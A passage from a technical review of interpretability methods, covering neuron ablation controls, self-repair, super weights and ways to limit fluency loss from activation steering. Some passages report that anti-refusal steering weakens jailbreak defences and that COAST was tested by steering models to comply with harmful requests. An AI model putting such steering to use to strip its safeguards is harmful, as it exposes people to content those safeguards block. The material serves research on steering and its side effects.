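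The choice of other traits to test also matters. In the syntactic-agreement study, two rules about agreement between determiners and nouns shared 86% of their units, so harm to one after an intervention on the other would not indicate general damage. Similarly, when Tang and colleagues switched off Spanish neurons, French answers got much worse, possibly because the two languages share functions. Testing both related and unrelated languages would help distinguish shared functions from damage to the whole model.

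*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. One of its examples is steering a model to rely on a text in the prompt when that text contradicts what the model learned in training.

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Test in this example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity, general knowledge and arithmetic |
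| Control | Traits closely related to the target | Correct answers from memory when the prompt supplies no text |
| Robust | The same related traits under unfamiliar conditions | Correct answers when the prompt contains a distracting, irrelevant text |

Steering made models follow the supplied text more often, and the models mostly passed the tests of fluency and closely related questions. But they also became more likely to take an answer from an irrelevant text. A researcher who ran only the first two tests would have missed this and judged the intervention precise.

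Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Five steering methods changed Llama 3.1 8B's safety score on plainly harmful requests, originally 0.97, by between −0.10 and +0.01. When the harmful requests included a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), the score was originally 0.55 and fell by between 0.19 and 0.30. This jailbreak score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Jailbreaks seem to make the model's activations resemble those for harmless requests, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests also affects disguised harmful ones.

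Most earlier work would not have detected this. Of the 12 steering papers and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight checked fluency or general abilities, two checked a related trait (one only partly), and none tested robust specificity.

These experiments steered with directions, but similar tests would work for neurons. Tests of French neurons might cover English arithmetic, Spanish text, and Spanish that is full of slang or mixed with another language.

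### Compensation can hide a real role

The backup components described earlier can compensate for an ablated component, making it look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this compensation between whole attention layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it for single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models.

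They start from a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its output itself adds to the score of the correct next token. It leaves out any influence the head has through later components. Self-repair is the part of the lost direct effect that the rest of the model restores:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An experimenter who measured only the 0.2 drop would underestimate the head's normal contribution by more than half.

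Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. An ablation result therefore can't be corrected by a fixed factor.

Some self-repair comes from feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier component's output and cancel less when that component is switched off. Another part, possibly 30%, comes from the rescaling of the residual stream before the final scores. Removing a head's output often makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains.

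For example, suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Removing the head alone would lower the score to 9.5. If the removal also shortens the stream enough that the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%, the score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score then drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the missing head.

This effect depends on the value that replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which the head contributed most. The remaining contributions grew on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 99% when they used the mean, and on 91% when they used a value from unrelated text. For another head, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been contributing to it.

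The 0.80 nats in the perplexity example include the effect of any compensation, so the French neurons' usual contribution could be greater. Measuring direct effects as well as total ones, or switching off likely backups at the same time, can reveal some of this compensation. The evidence so far concerns attention heads and layers, and compensation for scattered language neurons could be stronger or weaker.

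### A large effect need not be specific

Removing certain parts of a model ruins everything it writes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single number from a model's weight matrices could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such a number a super weight, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama has only one.

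Super weights are in the output matrix of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer, so each one is a single coordinate of a neuron's output vector. Holding that neuron at zero would also remove the super weight's contribution, and would presumably do at least as much harm as removing the weight alone.

A super weight creates an extremely large activation that persists through the later layers whatever the prompt. According to Apple researchers, this activation makes very common words such as "the" less likely. Without it, those words become much more likely, and words that carry meaning become less likely. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, does little harm.

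*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed that removing weights Yu and colleagues had already located damages five models. In two of them, both OLMo models, perplexity rose about 3,700-fold and 4,400-fold. But removing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. The size of the damage also depends on how it is measured. In the larger OLMo model, perplexity rose from under 10 to 42,024, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

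*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports a similar collapse after masking just three "neurons" in a model with 72 billion parameters. Most of the critical neurons in the 21 models it covers are outputs of feed-forward blocks, not hidden coordinates. The collapse can be sudden. When a 70-billion-parameter model was asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron masked, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three.

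In three models of about this size, masking the critical neurons reduced scores to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, code, mathematics and following instructions. A researcher who tested only French might have concluded that these were the model's most important French neurons. The researcher could discover the mistake by testing other languages or tasks, but not by using a matched random control, because a random set would almost never include a critical neuron.

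Selectors differ in how likely they are to pick such components. In the smaller OLMo model, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest activations on each of 1,000 texts. LAPE should mostly exclude neurons that are active on everything, but a selector that scores neurons by their effect on French output, without comparing other languages, could easily rank them highest.

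### What each pattern of results allows one to conclude

Few experiments include every control, so the table matches each pattern with the studies that fit it best.

| Pattern | Conclusion it allows | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The target trait suffers most, other traits suffer little, and random neurons do little | The neurons contribute specifically to the target | Tang and colleagues' perplexity tests, except for pairs such as Chinese and Japanese |
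| The target suffers most, but other traits clearly suffer too, and random neurons do little | The neurons matter for the target but are only partly specific | Tang and colleagues' written answers |
| The target and other traits suffer about equally, and random neurons do little | The neurons are important but not specific | Zhao and colleagues' middle-layer neurons; Tezuka and Inoue's inbound neurons in Llama 3; whole components in Li and Subramani's tests |
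| The chosen neurons do no more harm than random ones | The test gives no evidence that the neurons matter for this ability | LAPE's neurons on the multiple-choice tests of Le and Li |
| Deactivation has little effect | The neurons may be unnecessary, other components may compensate, or the new value may be too close to the usual one | English neurons that Gurgurov and colleagues set to zero |
| Switching off neurons for opposite traits moves the output in opposite directions | The neurons influence the trait, but without a random control the loss of fluency may be general | Lai and colleagues' polite and impolite neurons |
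| Amplifying different sets produces different, matching traits | The sets can steer the model at that dose, but the model may not normally use them this way | Kojima and colleagues' tests in XGLM and BLOOM |
| One amplified neuron produces the trait, and random neurons at the same dose produce it much less or not at all | The neuron can steer the model at that dose, but it may not be necessary for the trait | Liu's neuron that switches English to Chinese; Chawla and Dhiman's distant tone |
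| The experimenter adjusts the intervention until the target suffers, without random neurons or other traits for comparison | The intervention can harm the target, but the harm may be general | Zheng and colleagues' emotion and rhetoric neurons |

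## Can the loss of fluency be reduced?

Several methods reduce the damage from steering, but most of the evidence comes from tests of ability, which can miss a loss of fluency. As described earlier, steering was more effective when it added to activations instead of replacing them and when it left out neurons that two styles share, so these precautions may allow smaller doses. Other methods correct the word probabilities after the intervention, choose a separate dose for each neuron, intervene only when necessary, or look for the least disruptive change.

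### Contrastive decoding

After switching off style neurons, Lai and colleagues tried to restore fluency with contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing two sets of predictions. They adapted *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a version designed to make models more factual.

The method relies on the fact that the unembedding can turn the residual stream into word probabilities after any layer, not just the last. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, a model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is about equally likely at every layer, but the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later ones. Favouring words that gain probability late should therefore favour the fact over the plausible guess. For each new token, the method works as follows:

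1. Compute the word probabilities after the final layer, $q_N$, and after several earlier layers.
2. Choose the earlier layer $M$ whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence.
3. Discard every word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.
4. Score the remaining words by how much they gained between layer $M$ and the final layer, and apply softmax to the scores.

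In symbols, the score of word $w$ is

$$s_w=\ln\frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)}\quad\text{if } q_N(w)\ge 0.1\,\max_u q_N(u),\qquad s_w=-\infty\ \text{otherwise}$$

Suppose a model is rewriting a sentence in a formal style and has written "We were" so far. The rest of the probability is spread over words below the threshold.

| Word | Layer $M$ | Final layer | Ratio | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
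| exceedingly | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.75 |
| banana | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0 |

The threshold is 0.05, so "banana" is excluded. Without the threshold, it would be the most likely of the three, because its tiny probability grew tenfold. Lai and colleagues print the threshold without the factor of 0.1. Taken literally, their formula would keep only the most likely word, so the comparison could never change the model's choice.

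Chuang and colleagues choose layer $M$ from a broad range of layers, while Lai and colleagues use only the last four candidates, because most style neurons are near the end of the network. When Lai and colleagues rewrote toxic text as neutral, accuracy was 55.4% with late layers and 49.3% with the early layers they associate with DoLa. Deactivation without contrast gave 52.6%, which is better than contrasting with early layers.

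The next table shows the effect on style accuracy and on perplexity under GPT-2. "Off" means the source style's neurons are set to zero.

| Direction | Accuracy: unaltered, off, off with contrast (%) | Perplexity: unaltered, off, off with contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic to neutral | 47.67, 52.63, 55.36 | 113.84, not given, 85.65 |
| Informal to formal | 80.00, 80.53, 80.80 | 92.53, 104.17, 90.79 |
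| Formal to informal | 11.20, 13.63, 14.40 | 87.69, 96.83, 81.46 |
| Impolite to polite | 79.50, 80.06, 80.63 | 105.35, 127.26, 104.92 |
| Polite to impolite | 14.80, 19.37, 23.27 | 92.34, 105.12, 83.36 |

In all four directions where the comparison is possible, contrastive decoding more than reversed the rise in perplexity and also increased style accuracy. For toxic text, perplexity ended 25% below that of the unaltered model.

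### Repair or disguise?

With contrastive decoding, perplexity fell below its original level in all 12 directions that Lai and colleagues tested. If the decoding step only repaired the damage, perplexity should have returned to roughly that level. The step may simply make any text more predictable to GPT-2, whether or not some neurons are off. Measuring perplexity with contrastive decoding alone would show whether it does, but they report only accuracy for that condition.

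More predictable text isn't always more fluent, because repetition also lowers perplexity. Chuang and colleagues found that their method sometimes made models repeat earlier sentences, especially in long answers, so they added a repetition penalty. They also warned that reducing the earlier layers' contribution could in principle produce ungrammatical text, although they didn't see this happen. The style sentences are short, so long loops are unlikely, but counting distinct word pairs would have been an easy way to check for repetition.

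The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Lai and colleagues argue that deactivation makes the model string together target-style words, and that the contrast lowers the probability of those that don't fit. The formula can lower the probability of a word that is already likely at layer $M$. But it raises the probability of a word that becomes more likely after layer $M$, such as "exceedingly" in the example, whether or not it fits the sentence.

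The accuracy results suggest that the contrast mostly strengthens the steering. Adding it to deactivation raised accuracy in all four directions tested, by 0.4 to 5.0 points, but without deactivation it lowered accuracy in all four, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. This would happen if switching off neurons raises the probability of target-style words in the last layers and the contrast then amplifies that increase.

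Two measures of whether the rewritten sentences kept their meaning gave different results. The full method's outputs were less similar to the input than the unaltered model's in all 12 directions when compared using LaBSE sentence vectors. The largest drop, from 0.70 to 0.54, was for modern to Shakespearean English. But they were more similar in eight of the 12 directions when measured with BLEURT. Some loss of similarity is expected, since the unaltered model often copied its input.

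Contrastive decoding acts only on the final choice of word, so it can't restore what deactivation removed from the residual stream. The neurons stay at zero, and later layers still receive the altered input. Contrastive decoding might still improve the text by making better choices among the remaining words. But we can't tell from the perplexity figures alone whether the sentences are better or just more predictable. Human ratings of the same sentences with and without the contrast would be much stronger evidence.

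### Giving each neuron its own dose

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) tries to prevent the loss of fluency instead of correcting it afterwards. The method multiplies the activation of every feed-forward neuron by its own factor. It makes large changes to neurons that strongly affect the target behaviour but have little effect on ordinary text. This addresses the problem of polysemantic neurons, because the method makes smaller changes to neurons that also matter for ordinary text.

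Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the factor that multiplies neuron $j$'s activation, so $\Delta_j=0.2$ gives a factor of 1.2 and $\Delta_j=-0.2$ gives a factor of 0.8. The method needs two numbers for each neuron.

The benefit $g_j$ is the gradient of the target behaviour with respect to the neuron's factor. To reduce toxicity, Wu and colleagues collected 500 toxic continuations written by the model itself and had another language model mark the toxic words. The benefit is how fast those words become less likely as the neuron is scaled up. To reduce false answers, they marked the key words in the model's own true answers, 133 for Llama 3.1 8B and 108 for Qwen3-4B, and measured how fast those words become more likely. For small changes, the total gain is $\sum_j g_j\Delta_j$.

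The cost $F_j$ measures how much the neuron disturbs ordinary output. The model continues passages from Wikipedia, and the experimenters calculate how the log-probability of each continuation responds to the neuron's factor. Squaring these gradients and averaging them gives $F_j$, a quantity known as Fisher information. The disturbance, measured by KL divergence from the unaltered model's output, is then approximately

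$$\text{disturbance}\approx\tfrac12\sum_j F_j\,\Delta_j^2$$

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change because it is zero when nothing changes and never negative, so its slope at that point must be zero.

The task is to get the largest gain without letting the disturbance exceed a budget $\epsilon$. At the best solution, a little more budget must buy the same gain whichever neuron it goes to. Increasing $\Delta_j$ slightly brings a gain at the rate $g_j$ and uses up budget at the rate $F_j\Delta_j$. The ratio $g_j/(F_j\Delta_j)$ must therefore be equal for all neurons, which means that $\Delta_j=c\,g_j/F_j$ for some constant $c$. Putting this into the budget gives

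$$\tfrac12 c^2\sum_k\frac{g_k^2}{F_k}=\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_j=\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/F_k}}\;\frac{g_j}{F_j}$$

For example, two neurons might have benefits of 2 and 1, costs of 4 and 0.5, and a shared budget of 0.02. The sum under the root is 4/4 + 1/0.5 = 3, so $c=\sqrt{0.04/3}\approx 0.115$. The changes to the two neurons are 0.115 × 2/4 = 0.058 and 0.115 × 1/0.5 = 0.231. The table compares this with two cruder rules that use the same budget.

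| Rule | Change to neuron 1 | Change to neuron 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit divided by cost | 0.058 | 0.231 | 0.35 |
| Same change for both | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.28 |
| Only the neuron with the larger benefit | 0.100 | 0 | 0.20 |

Ranking by gradient alone would choose neuron 1, which is the worse choice here because each unit of change disturbs ordinary text so much.

In practice, Wu and colleagues add the median cost to every $F_j$ to avoid enormous changes to neurons whose cost is near zero. For toxicity they also keep every factor between 0.25 and 1.75. The factors don't depend on the text, so one can multiply them into the output vectors once, and the altered model runs as fast as the original.

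### What CANS achieved

In the toxicity test, the model continued 600 prompts 25 times each, and a prompt counted as toxic if at least one continuation was toxic. In the hallucination test, a trained judge decided whether answers to 400 questions were true. Capability is the average score on MMLU, BBH (reasoning problems) and IFEval (following instructions that a program can check). Each cell gives the percentage of toxic prompts or false answers, then the capability score.

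| Test | Model | Unaltered | AURA | Uniform scaling | Further training | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama 2 7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 21.5 / 35.2 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 17.8 / 34.6 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 10.8 / 73.0 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 4.5 / 73.9 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 17.0 / 72.5 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 12.0 / 71.5 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 31.0 / 72.4 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 28.8 / 73.5 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

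AURA is the damping method described earlier, designed to reduce toxicity. Uniform scaling applies the same factor to the neurons with the largest gradients, using 8,000 neurons for toxicity and 1,000 for hallucination.

CANS reduced toxicity more than the other methods in both models, with no loss of capability. The small gains are probably noise. In Llama 3.1 8B, an older method that turns down 68 neurons chosen by a classifier reached an even lower hallucination rate than CANS, 0.25%, but capability fell by 17 points. No method reduced hallucination much in Qwen3-4B. When CANS made Llama 3 8B refuse more harmful requests, capability fell by 3.6 points, compared with 8.6 for uniform scaling.

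The comparison with uniform scaling suggests that taking cost into account helps, but CANS also changes all the neurons by different amounts, while uniform scaling changes a selected few by the same amount. Running CANS with equal costs for every neuron would isolate the effect of the cost estimate.

MMLU, BBH and IFEval don't measure fluency directly. MMLU is multiple choice, BBH counts only the final answer, and a clumsy text can satisfy IFEval if it follows the instructions. In the persona experiments by Izawa and colleagues, MMLU scores barely changed even when the text became incoherent. BBH and IFEval require the model to write, so a complete collapse in fluency would lower their scores, but a moderate loss might not.

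Wu and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the steered continuations or any rating of their fluency. This omission matters most for toxicity, because a garbled continuation isn't toxic either. The hallucination rate has a similar weakness, because the judge accepted "I don't know" as a true answer and that phrase was among the words CANS learned to promote. Part of the improvement could therefore come from answering fewer questions.

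The limit on KL divergence gives fluency some indirect protection. If the model's probabilities for ordinary continuations hardly change, its ordinary writing should stay about as fluent. But the limit applies to continuations of Wikipedia text, not to the prompts where the steering has its main effect.

The disturbance estimate also treats neurons' effects as independent. The real disturbance is twice the estimate if two neurons affect the output identically and change by the same amount, and zero if their effects cancel. Wu and colleagues checked the approximation by halving the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, and nearly all the predicted disturbances were within 20% of the measured ones. So the error seems tolerable for changes of this size, though it could be larger for neurons that serve as backups for each other.

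Scaling may be a poor way to change the language a model writes in, because French neurons are almost inactive in English text and multiplying a value near zero barely changes it. The gradients for these neurons are also near zero, so CANS would leave them almost unchanged. The same method of weighing benefit against loss of fluency could apply to values added to activations, but it would need new gradients for those additions.

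### Intervening only when a detector fires

An intervention can't reduce fluency on text where it isn't applied. This is the reasoning behind detector-gated steering, which Ke and colleagues used to correct models that call tools unnecessarily or fail to call them when needed.

Their system reads the activations of selected neurons at the last token of the prompt. One probe estimates the risk of a needless tool call. If that risk exceeds 0.7, the system adds a direction that discourages tool calls. Otherwise, a second probe estimates the risk that the model will omit a needed call, and if that exceeds 0.7, the system adds a direction that encourages calls. If neither risk exceeds 0.7, the model runs unchanged. The steering applies only to the last prompt token and the first five tokens of the reply.

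The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent.

| Steering | Prompts steered | Needless calls | Needed calls made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.1 | 75.6 |
| Against calls, on every prompt | 100 | 0.6 | 51.1 |
| Towards calls, on every prompt | 100 | 57.6 | 91.1 |
| As the probes decide | 28 | 3.4 | 91.1 |
| As a perfect detector would decide | 26 | 0.6 | 91.1 |

Discouraging calls on every prompt nearly eliminated the needless ones but also stopped the model from making about a third of the calls it should have made. With the probes, needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% and needed calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%, averaged over six models.

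The rise in needed calls depends on the direction that encourages calls as well as on the detector. Steering towards calls on every prompt produced just as many needed calls. The detector lets the system use both directions without one cancelling the other's effect. Random controls, discussed in the previous section, confirm that the choice of which prompts to steer matters.

These figures measure tool use, and there is little evidence on fluency. Ke and colleagues checked for empty replies and for replies of at least 12 words in which fewer than 35% of the words were distinct. They found neither in Qwen3-4B, even when they steered every prompt. The check is lenient, since a reply consisting of "The boy is pushing the girl" written twice would pass.

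A test on When2Tool, another set of questions about tool use, is more informative because it used three times the dose. Steering the prompts the detector had flagged produced no collapsed replies, while steering the same number of randomly chosen prompts produced some. So the intervention seems to do more harm where the model didn't need correcting.

Gating, which applies steering only when a detector flags the prompt, reduces how often damage occurs but does not make steering less damaging when it is applied. If steering spoils 10% of the replies it is applied to and the detector flags 28% of prompts, only 2.8% of all replies are spoiled, but each steered reply still has a 10% chance of being spoiled.

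The approach should therefore suit occasional errors, such as answering an Indonesian question in English. A detector could switch the intervention off whenever the model was about to use the right language. The intervention might also be brief, because in Liu's experiments with the language-switching neuron, the model mostly continued in Chinese after the intervention stopped. A style that has to last through the whole text is harder, because if the detector fires on almost every token, gating does little to preserve fluency.

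### Minimising collateral change

For steering directions, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method named COAST that looks for the least disruptive way to reach a given strength of steering. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along directions that represent other features. If the intervention changes the residual stream vector from $h$ to $x$, the damage is

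$$J(x)=(x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it by averaging $hh^{\top}$ over ordinary text, so the penalty is larger in directions where the model's activations are usually large. COAST then minimises $J$ while keeping the vector at its original length and bringing it to a chosen alignment with the steering direction.

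Rotating $h$ straight towards the steering direction until it reaches the required alignment is the best solution when equal changes in every direction carry the same penalty. When the penalties differ, a less direct route can be better. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, $h$ is (0, 0.8, 0.6), and the steering direction is the first coordinate, which has to reach 0.6. A change in the second coordinate carries ten times the penalty of an equal change in either of the others.

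| Method | New vector | Change in the second coordinate | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rotation | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | −0.16 | 0.63 |
| Least collateral damage | (0.60, 0.73, 0.32) | −0.07 | 0.48 |

Both vectors have length 1 and the same alignment with the steering direction. The better solution changes the coordinate where changes do more damage by a smaller amount, and makes up for it by changing the other coordinate more. A real model has thousands of coordinates and there is no simple formula for the answer, so COAST starts from the direct rotation and improves it in small steps.

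Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by steering four models to comply with harmful requests. At equal success rates, it preserved up to 20 percentage points more accuracy on ordinary tasks than plain vector addition, but direct rotation did almost as well. The next table gives averages over all steering strengths, with direct rotation first and COAST second.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Perplexity | Task accuracy (%) |
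|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7, 52.1 | 6.60, 6.53 | 66.0, 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7, 54.8 | 5.67, 5.56 | 60.1, 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6, 6.9 | 2.81, 2.80 | 71.4, 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3, 19.5 | 2.15, 2.15 | 71.9, 72.2 |

Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from rotating the vector without changing its length, and very little from the cost matrix. Averaging over all steering strengths may hide a larger benefit at high strengths. Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as their measure of collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six tasks. But they produced these correlations by varying the steering strength, so almost any measure that increases with strength would show a similar correlation.

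They did not test the method on individual neurons. With one neuron, there would be little to optimise, because the push always follows that neuron's output vector and only its size can vary. With many neurons in a layer, one could choose the amount $b_i$ to add to each activation so that together they reach the required alignment with the least damage. If $d$ is the steering direction and one ignores interactions between neurons and the condition on length, the best amounts are proportional to

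$$b_i\propto\frac{d\cdot v_i}{v_i^{\top}\Sigma\,v_i}$$

Like CANS, COAST divides a benefit by a measure of disturbance. CANS measures the disturbance in the model's output, after all the later layers have acted, while COAST measures it in the residual stream at the point of intervention. The CANS measure is probably safer for neurons, because later layers can amplify a small change in the stream, as Liu suspects they do for the language-switching neuron.

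Restoring the stream vector's length would be easy to try even with one neuron. In Liu's units, a push of 1.5 budgets makes the vector about 1.8 times as long, so what later layers add is only about 55% of its normal size relative to the vector. Rescaling would correct that imbalance but wouldn't change the vector's direction, so it would help only if the extra length contributes to the collapse.
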